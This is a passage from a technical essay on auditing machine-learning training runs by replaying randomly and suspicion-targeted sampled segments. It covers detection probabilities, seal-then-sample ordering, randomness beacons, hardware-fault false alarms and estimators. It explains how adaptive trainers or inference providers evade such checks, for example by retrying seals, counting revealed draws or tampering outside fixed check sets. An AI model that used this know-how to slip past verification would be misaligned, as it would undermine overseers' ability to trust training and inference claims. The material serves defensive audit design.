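The savings require knowledge that a real verifier doesn't have. Xia and colleagues knew which steps were false, so they knew how many were in the group and could stop at 12 draws or at six. They acknowledge that both numbers are unknown in a real audit. If a verifier planned for two of five false steps in the group and the group held none, its 12 draws would hit a false step only 10.9 percent of the time, by the same formula, compared with 48.0 percent for 12 uniform draws. If the group held none of the ten false steps in the six-draw audit, the six draws would hit one 10.5 percent of the time, compared with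 47.8 percent for six uniform draws.

A verifier who wants a 90 percent chance of detection against five false steps, wherever they rank, has to assume the score captures none of them. That requires 46 draws and the longer audit, so the verifier gives up the 49 percent saving. Without a reliable estimate of capture, it is probably better to keep the budget fixed and use the score to improve the odds against careless trainers.

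The times are also imprecise, because most medians come from three audits of the same honest run, on a machine where other jobs were competing for the processor and storage. In a separate test with only two draws, one audit took 45 seconds and the other two took about 250. The direction of the results is believable because the numbers of draws differ so much, but 49 and 67 percent are only rough estimates.

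Xia and colleagues also timed one audit of each kind on each tampered run, stopping at the first failure. With the two-stage rule, the verifier rejected the two learning-rate runs after 87 and 50 seconds, compared with 109 and 83 seconds for uniform selection. For the skipped updates, the two-stage rule was slower, taking 161 seconds compared with 118. Each audit used a single random draw, so any of these differences could be due to chance.

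### Why fewer draws may not save as much replay

In the first of these comparisons, the number of draws fell by 68 percent, but the time fell by only 49 percent. This is partly because an audit has fixed work, such as loading the model, which takes the same time for six draws as for 60. The rest depends on how much training the verifier has to repeat for each draw.

Xia and colleagues' verifier draws a step, loads the last checkpoint before it and replays everything up to that step. With a checkpoint every five steps, this means between one and five steps of replay. If the step is the first after a checkpoint, the verifier also replays the previous five, because it needs the loss from the step before to check the reported loss change. The time for an audit is then roughly

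time = startup + sum over draws of (loading + steps replayed × time per step + checking)

On a seven-billion-parameter model, loading a checkpoint that the machine had recently used took about 0.1 seconds, and replaying each step took about 3.5 seconds. Replay time therefore depends much more on the number of steps replayed than on the number of checkpoints loaded.

The repetition adds up quickly when the verifier handles each draw separately. If it draws all 100 steps of the run, each group of five takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 steps of replay. That makes 300 steps for the 20 groups, plus 95 for the extra loss checks, or 395 in all. Xia and colleagues' audits of every step did replay 395 steps and took a median of 766 seconds. At the same average of 3.95 steps per draw, 37 uniform draws replay about 146 steps, more than the 100 in the run.

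Replaying the whole run once from start to finish would check all 100 steps. At the pace of the 766-second audits, this would take around 200 seconds, less than the 265 seconds for 37 uniform draws, so the uniform audit was a weak baseline. The two-stage audits of 135 and 63 seconds would still have been faster than a full replay, though the 135-second audit's advantage would be smaller than the reported reduction in time suggests.

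A verifier can remove the repetition by replaying each stretch only once, even if several draws need it. This helps a large audit more than a small one, because a large audit has more overlap to remove. In Xia and colleagues' simulation of a 200-step run, finding a single false step 90 percent of the time took 180 uniform draws or 33 two-stage draws. Without repetition, the uniform draws required 195 steps of replay and the two-stage draws 80. Two-stage sampling therefore reduced draws by a factor of 5.5 but replay by a factor of only 2.4.

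The overlap also affects detection, because a replay that starts at a checkpoint can cross a false step on the way to a later step that the verifier drew. This exposes the fraud even if the verifier never drew the false step. For five skipped updates in a 200-step run, ten uniform draws would include a skipped update 22.8 percent of the time, but their replays would cross one 55.0 percent of the time. The two-stage rule's replays would cross one 15.1, 54.9 and 37.7 percent of the time in the three runs. Uniform draws spread over more of the run, so crossing extra steps improves their detection rate more.

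Drawing whole segments avoids most of these complications. Each segment has its own starting checkpoint, draws never overlap, and every draw requires the same amount of replay. Apart from startup, the time is then nearly proportional to the number of draws.

### A mixing test on layers of a model

The closest thing to a test of a hybrid policy against an adaptive cheater comes from checking inference rather than training. In that problem, a client sends a prompt to a remote service and wants to know that the service ran the right model. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the service commits to the intermediate results of every layer. The client then chooses a few layers to check, whereas a client checking training would choose segments.

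Their client estimates from the weights how strongly a disturbance in each layer would change the output. A fixed rule checks the most influential layers that the client can afford. A provider who knows the rule can tamper with the other layers without any risk, so Baser and colleagues added a mixing weight γ. With probability γ the client checks the fixed set, and otherwise it picks at random among all the sets it can afford. The client decides only after the provider has committed. If c is now the smallest chance that any layer has in the random choice, every layer's chance of a check is at least

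(1 − γ)c

even if the provider knows the scores, the budget and γ. The floor is positive as long as the client can afford to check each layer on its own.

The experiments tested five values of γ against a provider who knew the policy. The provider tampered only outside the fixed set when the client always used that set, and tampered with the most influential layers when the client always chose at random.

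| Chance of using the fixed set (γ) | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 19.8% | 22.9% | 35.1% | 62.7% | 100% |
| Attacks missed that also changed the output | 10.6% | 6.8% | 5.4% | 4.2% | 4.0% |

The fixed set looks best if only the second row matters. Every attack on the remaining layers went undetected, but 96 percent of those attacks achieved nothing. Using the fixed set a quarter of the time gave more than half of the improvement in that row and hardly increased the number of missed attacks.

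The 4 percent figure offers limited reassurance because it is an average over attempts. A provider could try many changes in private and use only one that alters the output. With γ at 100 percent, the client would never check the layer concerned. Any lower value leaves some chance that the client checks it, which is why Baser and colleagues treat the floor as their worst-case guarantee and present the measured rates as evidence about one family of attacks.

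The result also doesn't carry over directly to suspicion scores. The fixed set resembles a policy that weights segments by value, because a provider who avoids the influential layers loses most of the effect of tampering. The fixed set would have done much worse in the test if the provider could have made an influential layer look unimportant.

Baser and colleagues' client also mixes differently, choosing one of two complete policies at random, while Xia and colleagues' verifier uses both policies in every audit. In the example with 200 segments, a verifier who flips a coin between ten draws from the group and ten uniform draws catches the fraud 60.6 percent of the time under full capture and 11.4 percent with no capture. The even split does better in both cases, at 83.0 and 12.3 percent. Under full capture, ten draws from the group often hit several fabricated segments when one would be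 enough, so spreading the targeted draws over all audits works better. Flipping a coin does slightly better only when exactly one fabricated segment is in the group, at 36.4 percent against 34.2.

### Square-root weighting

The verifier could also give each segment its own selection probability, rising smoothly with suspicion, instead of using a group. A result from airport screening gives a precise rule for this. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), William Press considered a population with one wrongdoer, where the authorities know the probability p_i that it is person i. At each check, they pick person i with probability q_i, and they may pick the same person more than once.

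If person i is the wrongdoer, finding them takes 1/q_i checks on average. Averaging over everyone who might be the wrongdoer gives

expected checks = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N

Picking people in proportion to suspicion (q_i = p_i) makes every term equal to 1, so the total is N. Picking them uniformly (q_i = 1/N) also gives N. Strong profiling is no better than ignoring the information, because the authorities keep checking the same innocent people. The total is smallest when q_i is proportional to the square root of p_i, and it then equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the p_i.

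Suppose one of 200 segments is fabricated. The 20 segments in the high-score group have a combined 80 percent chance of including it, or 4 percent each, and the other 180 share the remaining 20 percent, or 0.11 percent each. A group member is 36 times as likely to be the fabricated one, so it gets six times the weight, the square root of 36. The group then receives 40 percent of the checks, and the verifier needs 100 checks on average to find the fabricated segment, half as many as with uniform or proportional picking.

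This advantage depends on allowing repeats. An auditor has a numbered list of segments and doesn't need to replay the same one twice. If the auditor crosses off each segment after replaying it, uniform draws take 100.5 replays on average, and square-root weighting saves almost nothing over that. Going down the list from the most suspicious segment takes only 30.5 replays on average. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, found that descending order is optimal whenever the inspector has a list and recognizes the wrongdoer on sight. Under perfect recognition, the square-root rule is optimal when the inspector has no list and cannot avoid repeats.

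Press also covers inspectors who may fail to recognize the wrongdoer, which gives a reason for checking someone twice. If s_i is the chance of recognition, the best weights are proportional to √(p_i / s_i). This result assumes that each check has an independent chance of success, so it fits poorly when the misses come from a tolerance that lets some fabricated segments pass. Replaying a segment on the same hardware and software gives much the same error every time, so a fabricated segment that passed once would probably pass again.

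Press's aim also differs from an auditor's. He minimizes the time until the authorities find a wrongdoer who certainly exists, whereas an auditor has a fixed budget and may be looking at an honest run, in which the search would never end. Hoogstrate and Klaassen report that Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, argued for minimizing the chance of escape instead when the number of checks is limited. With ten replays and the probabilities above, the best choice by this measure is any ten members of the group, which gives a 40 percent chance of finding the fabricated segment. Square-root weights give each group member a 20 percent chance of replay and every other segment 3.3 percent, for a 16.7 percent chance of finding it. Uniform draws have a 5 percent chance.

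With a fixed budget, a verifier who multiplies each segment's share of the weight by the number of replays can get an inclusion probability above 1. For example, a segment with 15 percent of the weight and a budget of ten replays would get 1.5. The verifier has to cap such segments at 1 and divide the rest of the budget among the others. Meng pointed out the same problem in a later article by Press, which allowed the probability of checking someone to exceed 1.

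The assumption that fits worst is that the probabilities p_i stay the same whatever the inspector does. The 80 percent in the example would fall once an adaptive trainer knew that the verifier relied on it. Against such a trainer, the chance of detection from replaying only the group would drop from 40 percent to zero, while square-root weights would still give 3.3 percent. Those weights perform about as well as a hybrid policy with seven uniform draws and three from the group. They may be a sensible compromise, but Press's theorem gives no reason to prefer them in a single audit, and the verifier can set the same minimum chance of detection directly by choosing the number of uniform draws.

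## Running the audit and reading its result

A hybrid audit's detection probabilities hold only if its steps happen in the right order. A clean result can also be much weaker evidence than it seems.

### The order of work

Before training starts, the trainer and the verifier register the scoring formula, the size of the high-score group, the number of uniform and targeted draws, the tolerance and the source of randomness. The verifier has to commit too, because if it could change the formula after reading the log, nobody could calculate the audit's chance of catching anything.

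The trainer then trains the model and seals the log, committing to every checkpoint and every reported figure. Sealing fixes which segments are fabricated, as the detection formulas assume. In Xia and colleagues' design, the verifier checks that the sealed records form an unbroken chain and acknowledges the seal. Only randomness published after this acknowledgement can be used to select segments for replay.

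Next, the verifier computes the scores from the sealed figures. Both sides then rank the same numbers, and the trainer can no longer move a segment out of the high-score group. But before sealing, the trainer can still rank the segments privately and adjust the figures.

For the draw, Xia and colleagues combine the log's fingerprint with the first value a public randomness beacon emits after the acknowledgement, but their prototype used random numbers generated locally after sealing.

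The fingerprint alone would not be enough. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) studied the same problem for checks on a language model's answers. If the sample depends only on the provider's own records, the provider can change a record, see which parts the sample covers, and repeat until the sample misses the fabricated ones. With the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. In the example of 200 segments, the even split catches the fraud 83 percent of the time if all five fabricated segments are in the group, so a trainer who could retry would need about six attempts on average to escape.

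Fresh randomness doesn't help if the trainer can choose among several seals. A trainer could register ten versions of the log and present the one with the most favorable draw, which would raise a 4.8 percent chance of escape to 39 percent. Lim and Yong therefore require a single accepted seal per request and a beacon round that nobody can choose afterwards. They also warn that retrying under a new name must not give the provider another chance.

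The audit also depends on an honest record of when the trainer sealed the log. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) notes that a registration server could backdate a commitment or accept a second one under the same name, and no check on a single receipt would reveal either. It therefore requires receipts from several servers, so that cheating would require all of them to collude.

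The verifier then replays the drawn segments. Xia and colleagues treat a crash on the verifier's side as inconclusive, but a missing record on the trainer's side as grounds for rejection. Their verifier stops at the first failure, which is enough for a verdict. So in their 100-step audit, it never reached the skipped update at step 51, although the uniform draw had selected that step. A verifier who wants to know how much of a run is false has to replay every drawn segment.

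### When the trainer learns the draws during training

Revealing the draws only at the end of training means the trainer must keep every checkpoint. Nguyen and colleagues revealed them after each epoch instead, which reduced peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But the number of draws is fixed, so a trainer who counts them can tell when checking has ended.

The experiments used ten draws over 25 epochs. In a long training run, all ten fall before the last two epochs about 43 percent of the time, and a trainer who has seen the draws can then invent those two epochs without risk. If the draws had stayed hidden until the end, the audit would have caught a trainer who invented the last two epochs about 57 percent of the time.

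The leak begins before the last draw. When r draws are left for M remaining segments, each of those segments has an r/M chance of replay. For example, if eight of ten draws fall in the first half of a 200-segment run, each segment in the second half has a 2 percent chance of replay instead of 5 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing segments independently as a remedy, but they have not implemented this. With independent draws, every segment in this example would keep its 5 percent chance, and the number of replays would typically differ from the expected ten by about three.

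Suspicion scores make this harder because the verifier needs the whole log to rank the segments. A loss jump may rank first in the second epoch and fiftieth by the end of training. By the time the verifier knows which segments belong to the high-score group, the trainer may have deleted their checkpoints.

The verifier could make independent uniform draws during training and the targeted draws after sealing. The trainer would then have to keep the checkpoints or regenerate them. Jin and colleagues let a provider store only some checkpoints and recompute the others from the nearest earlier one. The recomputed checkpoint must match its committed fingerprint exactly, so this works only if training is reproducible bit for bit.

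Alternatively, the verifier could compare each segment with the ones before it and give it a higher chance of replay if its score exceeds a registered threshold. This needs no final ranking, but it makes the workload unpredictable. Two of the *K2-Horizon* models had 30 and 403 honest loss spikes over the same number of segments. If each spike fell in its own segment, a 30 percent chance of replay would mean about nine replays for one model and 120 for the other.

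### Honest segments that fail

An honest run can fail an audit because of hardware noise, and targeting can make this more likely. Suppose two honest segments out of 200 would fail their replay. Ten uniform draws would hit at least one 9.8 percent of the time. If both are in a high-score group of 20, the even split would hit at least one 47.5 percent of the time. Targeting finds honest segments that replay badly as easily as it finds crude fraud, if those segments score high.

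Su and colleagues found that honest gradient differences are typically larger early in training than later. The loss also tends to change fastest early on, so a score based on loss changes may favour the segments where honest replay is least exact. This evidence is indirect, because none of the replay experiments compares honest errors in high-scoring and ordinary segments.

The test uses the same batch to compute the gradient at the replayed end state and at the recorded one, then compares the differences with limits at 23 percentiles. The limits come from replaying honest training on several kinds of processor and recording the largest difference for each gradient entry. With limits set from the first 100 steps, the test rejected at most 0.433 percent of the next 3,000 honest steps. Calibrating on the noisy early steps keeps false alarms rare later, but it also lets a cheater make larger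 changes in those later steps without being detected.

The chance of rejecting an honest training run grows with the number of segments replayed. In a long training run where 0.433 percent of honest segments fail, Su and colleagues' formula for uniform draws gives a false rejection rate for the whole audit of about 4 percent with ten replays and 10 percent with 25. A hybrid audit needs the two-stage formula instead, with honest segments that fail replacing fabricated segments in the calculation.

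Su and colleagues triple the limits for actual use. Even then, limits calibrated on a mathematics dataset rejected 11 of 1,000 honest segments from training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. At that rate, an audit that replays ten segments would reject about one honest run in ten. Limits calibrated on Alpaca rejected none of the mathematics segments. Other changes, such as a different text length or a different verifier processor, caused at most one false rejection per 1,000 segments.

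Calibration therefore has to cover the conditions targeted draws favour, such as the start of training, restarts, loss spikes and changes of data. It also has to use the same segment length, since Jin and colleagues found that replay errors for honest training grow as replays cover more steps. Using more than one reference run would also help. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, replay wrongly rejected three honest convolutional networks of the middle size, but rejected none when the verifier calibrated with a new reference run.

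The verifier can calibrate the tolerance by scoring its own reference run and replaying the highest-ranked segments. If those segments show larger errors than the rest, a single tolerance loose enough to cover them would let a cheater hide larger deviations in any segment. The verifier could instead register a looser tolerance only for declared conditions, such as the first 1,000 steps. It should not tie the tolerance to the score itself, because a trainer could then raise a segment's score to get more lenient treatment.

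A high score alone does not show a violation, because the high-score group always contains the same number of segments, even when the run contains no violations. Some scores are also artifacts of the formula. In Xia and colleagues' prototype, for example, the data-position signal always adds one point to the first step because the count starts at zero.

### Following up a failure

Exact replay removes the need for a tolerance, but hardware faults can still make an honest segment fail. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults into the matrix multiplications of a small language model. Some faults raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. A suspicion score that includes gradient norms would rank such a segment near the top.

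The first step after a failure is to repeat the replay on another machine. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide a model for this in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They compared 15 faulty machines from a cloud platform with healthy ones, using software that made all the healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference came from the faulty machine. If two healthy machines produce the same result but it differs from the log, the logged result is wrong, although the trainer may not have cheated.

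Rerunning the segment on the trainer's original machine may settle the question if the same error appears again. If it does not, a fault is still possible, since Ma and colleagues found that errors often came in bursts between long stretches without any. On two machines, errors peaked in the first few steps, probably because starting the run put more load on the system.

Replaying the neighbouring segments can narrow down the cause of a failed check. Lim and Yong point out that one false boundary between two honest parts makes the checks on both sides fail. A checkpoint that was already damaged when the trainer committed it would also make both checks fail, if training continued from the undamaged state. A computing error during training makes only its own segment fail, because later steps continue correctly from the wrong state. A skipped segment also fails alone, so this test cannot distinguish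 a computing error from fraud.

The number of failures is more informative. Suppose hardware faults left six bad segments in an honest trainer's log of 1,000 segments. Ten uniform draws would hit at least one of them 5.9 percent of the time, but two or more only 0.13 percent. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that silent faults become more likely with more processors and longer runs. The two sides should therefore agree before training on how many failures the trainer may attribute to hardware and what evidence that requires, because otherwise a cheating trainer could attribute every failure to hardware.

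Trainers can also protect themselves with a test, proposed by Altenbernd and colleagues, that flags potentially harmful updates during training. The trainer can then recompute the step before the error enters the sealed log.

### What a clean result supports

If every replay passes, the uniform draws put an upper bound on how many segments were fabricated. The bound is the largest number of fabricated segments that the draws would miss entirely at least 5 percent of the time. If 50 of 200 segments were fabricated, ten uniform draws would miss all of them 5.2 percent of the time, and with 51 fabricated that chance falls to 4.9 percent. Ten passing replays therefore give 95 percent confidence that at most 50 segments, or a quarter of the run, were fabricated.

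The targeted draws support a much stronger conclusion, but only if the score works. The table gives the 95 percent limits for ten clean replays with a high-score group of 20.

| Draws from the group | Uniform draws | Limit without assumptions | Limit if all fabricated segments are in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 (25%) | 20 (10%) |
| 2 | 8 | 60 (30%) | 13 (6.5%) |
| 5 | 5 | 86 (43%) | 7 (3.5%) |
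| 8 | 2 | 148 (74%) | 4 (2%) |
| 10 | 0 | 183 (92%) | 3 (1.5%) |

With the even split, the limit is 3.5 percent if the score flags all the fabricated segments and 43 percent if the verifier doesn't know whether it does. Reporting only the smaller figure would be badly misleading. With no uniform draws, the trainer could have fabricated all 180 segments outside the group.

These limits assume that every fabricated segment fails its replay. If one in five would pass, the limit for ten uniform draws rises from 25 to about 32 percent. Lim and Yong similarly note that, in their cryptographic proofs, a stronger check on each part does not help with parts that nobody selects. In one test, they randomly sampled three of the 161 eligible parts, so a single false part among them had a 1.9 percent chance of selection.

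Ninety-five percent confidence means that a single audit would miss a larger fraud at most 5 percent of the time, not that there is a 95 percent chance the trainer was honest. Nguyen and colleagues let a scientist submit a new run after a rejection, so a cheater with a 5 percent chance of passing each time would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Their design records every attempt and verdict, so a reader can account for repeated attempts.

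If the limit is too high, the verifier can draw more segments from the same sealed log, as long as the trainer still has the checkpoints. Ten more clean draws after a uniform audit would lower the limit from 50 segments to 26. A single false segment could still easily go undetected. Even a perfect replay of the whole run would not show that the declared data were harmless.

### Estimating the fabricated share after failures

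If some replays fail, the share of failures is a poor estimate of the fabricated share, because a hybrid audit replays far more of the high-score group than of the rest. The verifier can correct this by dividing each failure by its segment's inclusion probability:

estimated share = (1/N) × sum of 1/p_i over the failed segments

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A fabricated segment adds 1/p_i to the sum with probability p_i and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The sum therefore equals, on average, the true number of fabricated segments.

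With the even split, a segment outside the group has an inclusion probability of 5/195, or 1/39. A group member can come up in either draw, so its probability is

5/20 + (15/20) × (5/195) = 7/26

A failure outside the group therefore counts as 39 segments, and a failure inside it as about 3.7. If three of the ten replays fail, two inside the group and one outside, the estimate is (3.7 + 3.7 + 39) / 200, or 23 percent. If all three are inside the group, the estimate is 5.6 percent. The uncorrected share is 30 percent in both cases.

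The estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single audit. If a run has five fabricated segments, all outside the group, the estimate has an 87.7 percent chance of being zero and is otherwise at least 39 segments. The verifier should therefore publish a confidence limit with the estimate.

The correction fails if some segments have an inclusion probability of zero. Those segments never appear among the failures, so the calculation never divides by zero and the result looks normal. If a verifier uses only targeted draws on a run with three fabricated segments in the targeted group and 40 outside it, the estimate averages three instead of 43.

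The verifier also needs to know the probabilities. They are easy to calculate for a group with a fixed number of draws, or for independent draws, but can be harder to calculate for other weighted rules. For a rule that drew steps without replacement in proportion to their size, Xia and colleagues estimated the detection probabilities from 2,000 simulated draws. Segments that the verifier replays only to follow up on a failure don't belong in the estimate, because the registered rule did not select them.

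### Faults and their signs

Some of these faults are visible in the registered plan before training starts, but others appear only in the sealed log or the replay results.

| Fault | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding leaves no uniform draws | The registered numbers assign the whole budget to the high-score group | Round the uniform share up before training |
| The trainer can choose among draws | There are several seals for one run, or no fixed rule for the beacon round | Accept one seal and fix the round in advance |
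| The trainer can count the remaining draws | The verifier reveals a fixed total in stages | Draw independently, or wait until after sealing |
| Scores rest only on reported values | Nobody has compared the figures with checkpoints outside the replayed segments | Recompute some weight changes from randomly chosen checkpoints |
| The log is smoother than comparable honest runs | Spikes, restarts or ordinary variation between batches are missing | Add uniform draws, but do not reject on this alone |
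| The log omits discarded branches | Step numbers or timestamps jump at restarts | Require a record of every attempt |
| Honest events fill the high-score group | Most of its members coincide with declared restarts or known spikes | Compare segments with their neighbours, or move draws to the uniform part |
| Calibration missed some conditions | Failures cluster early in training, after restarts or on one kind of processor | Replay honest segments from those conditions |
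| The tolerance is too loose | Errors in passing segments come close to the limit | Repeat those replays on matching hardware, or use exact replay |
| The estimate includes follow-up replays | The number of segments in the estimate exceeds the number drawn | Keep follow-up results separate |
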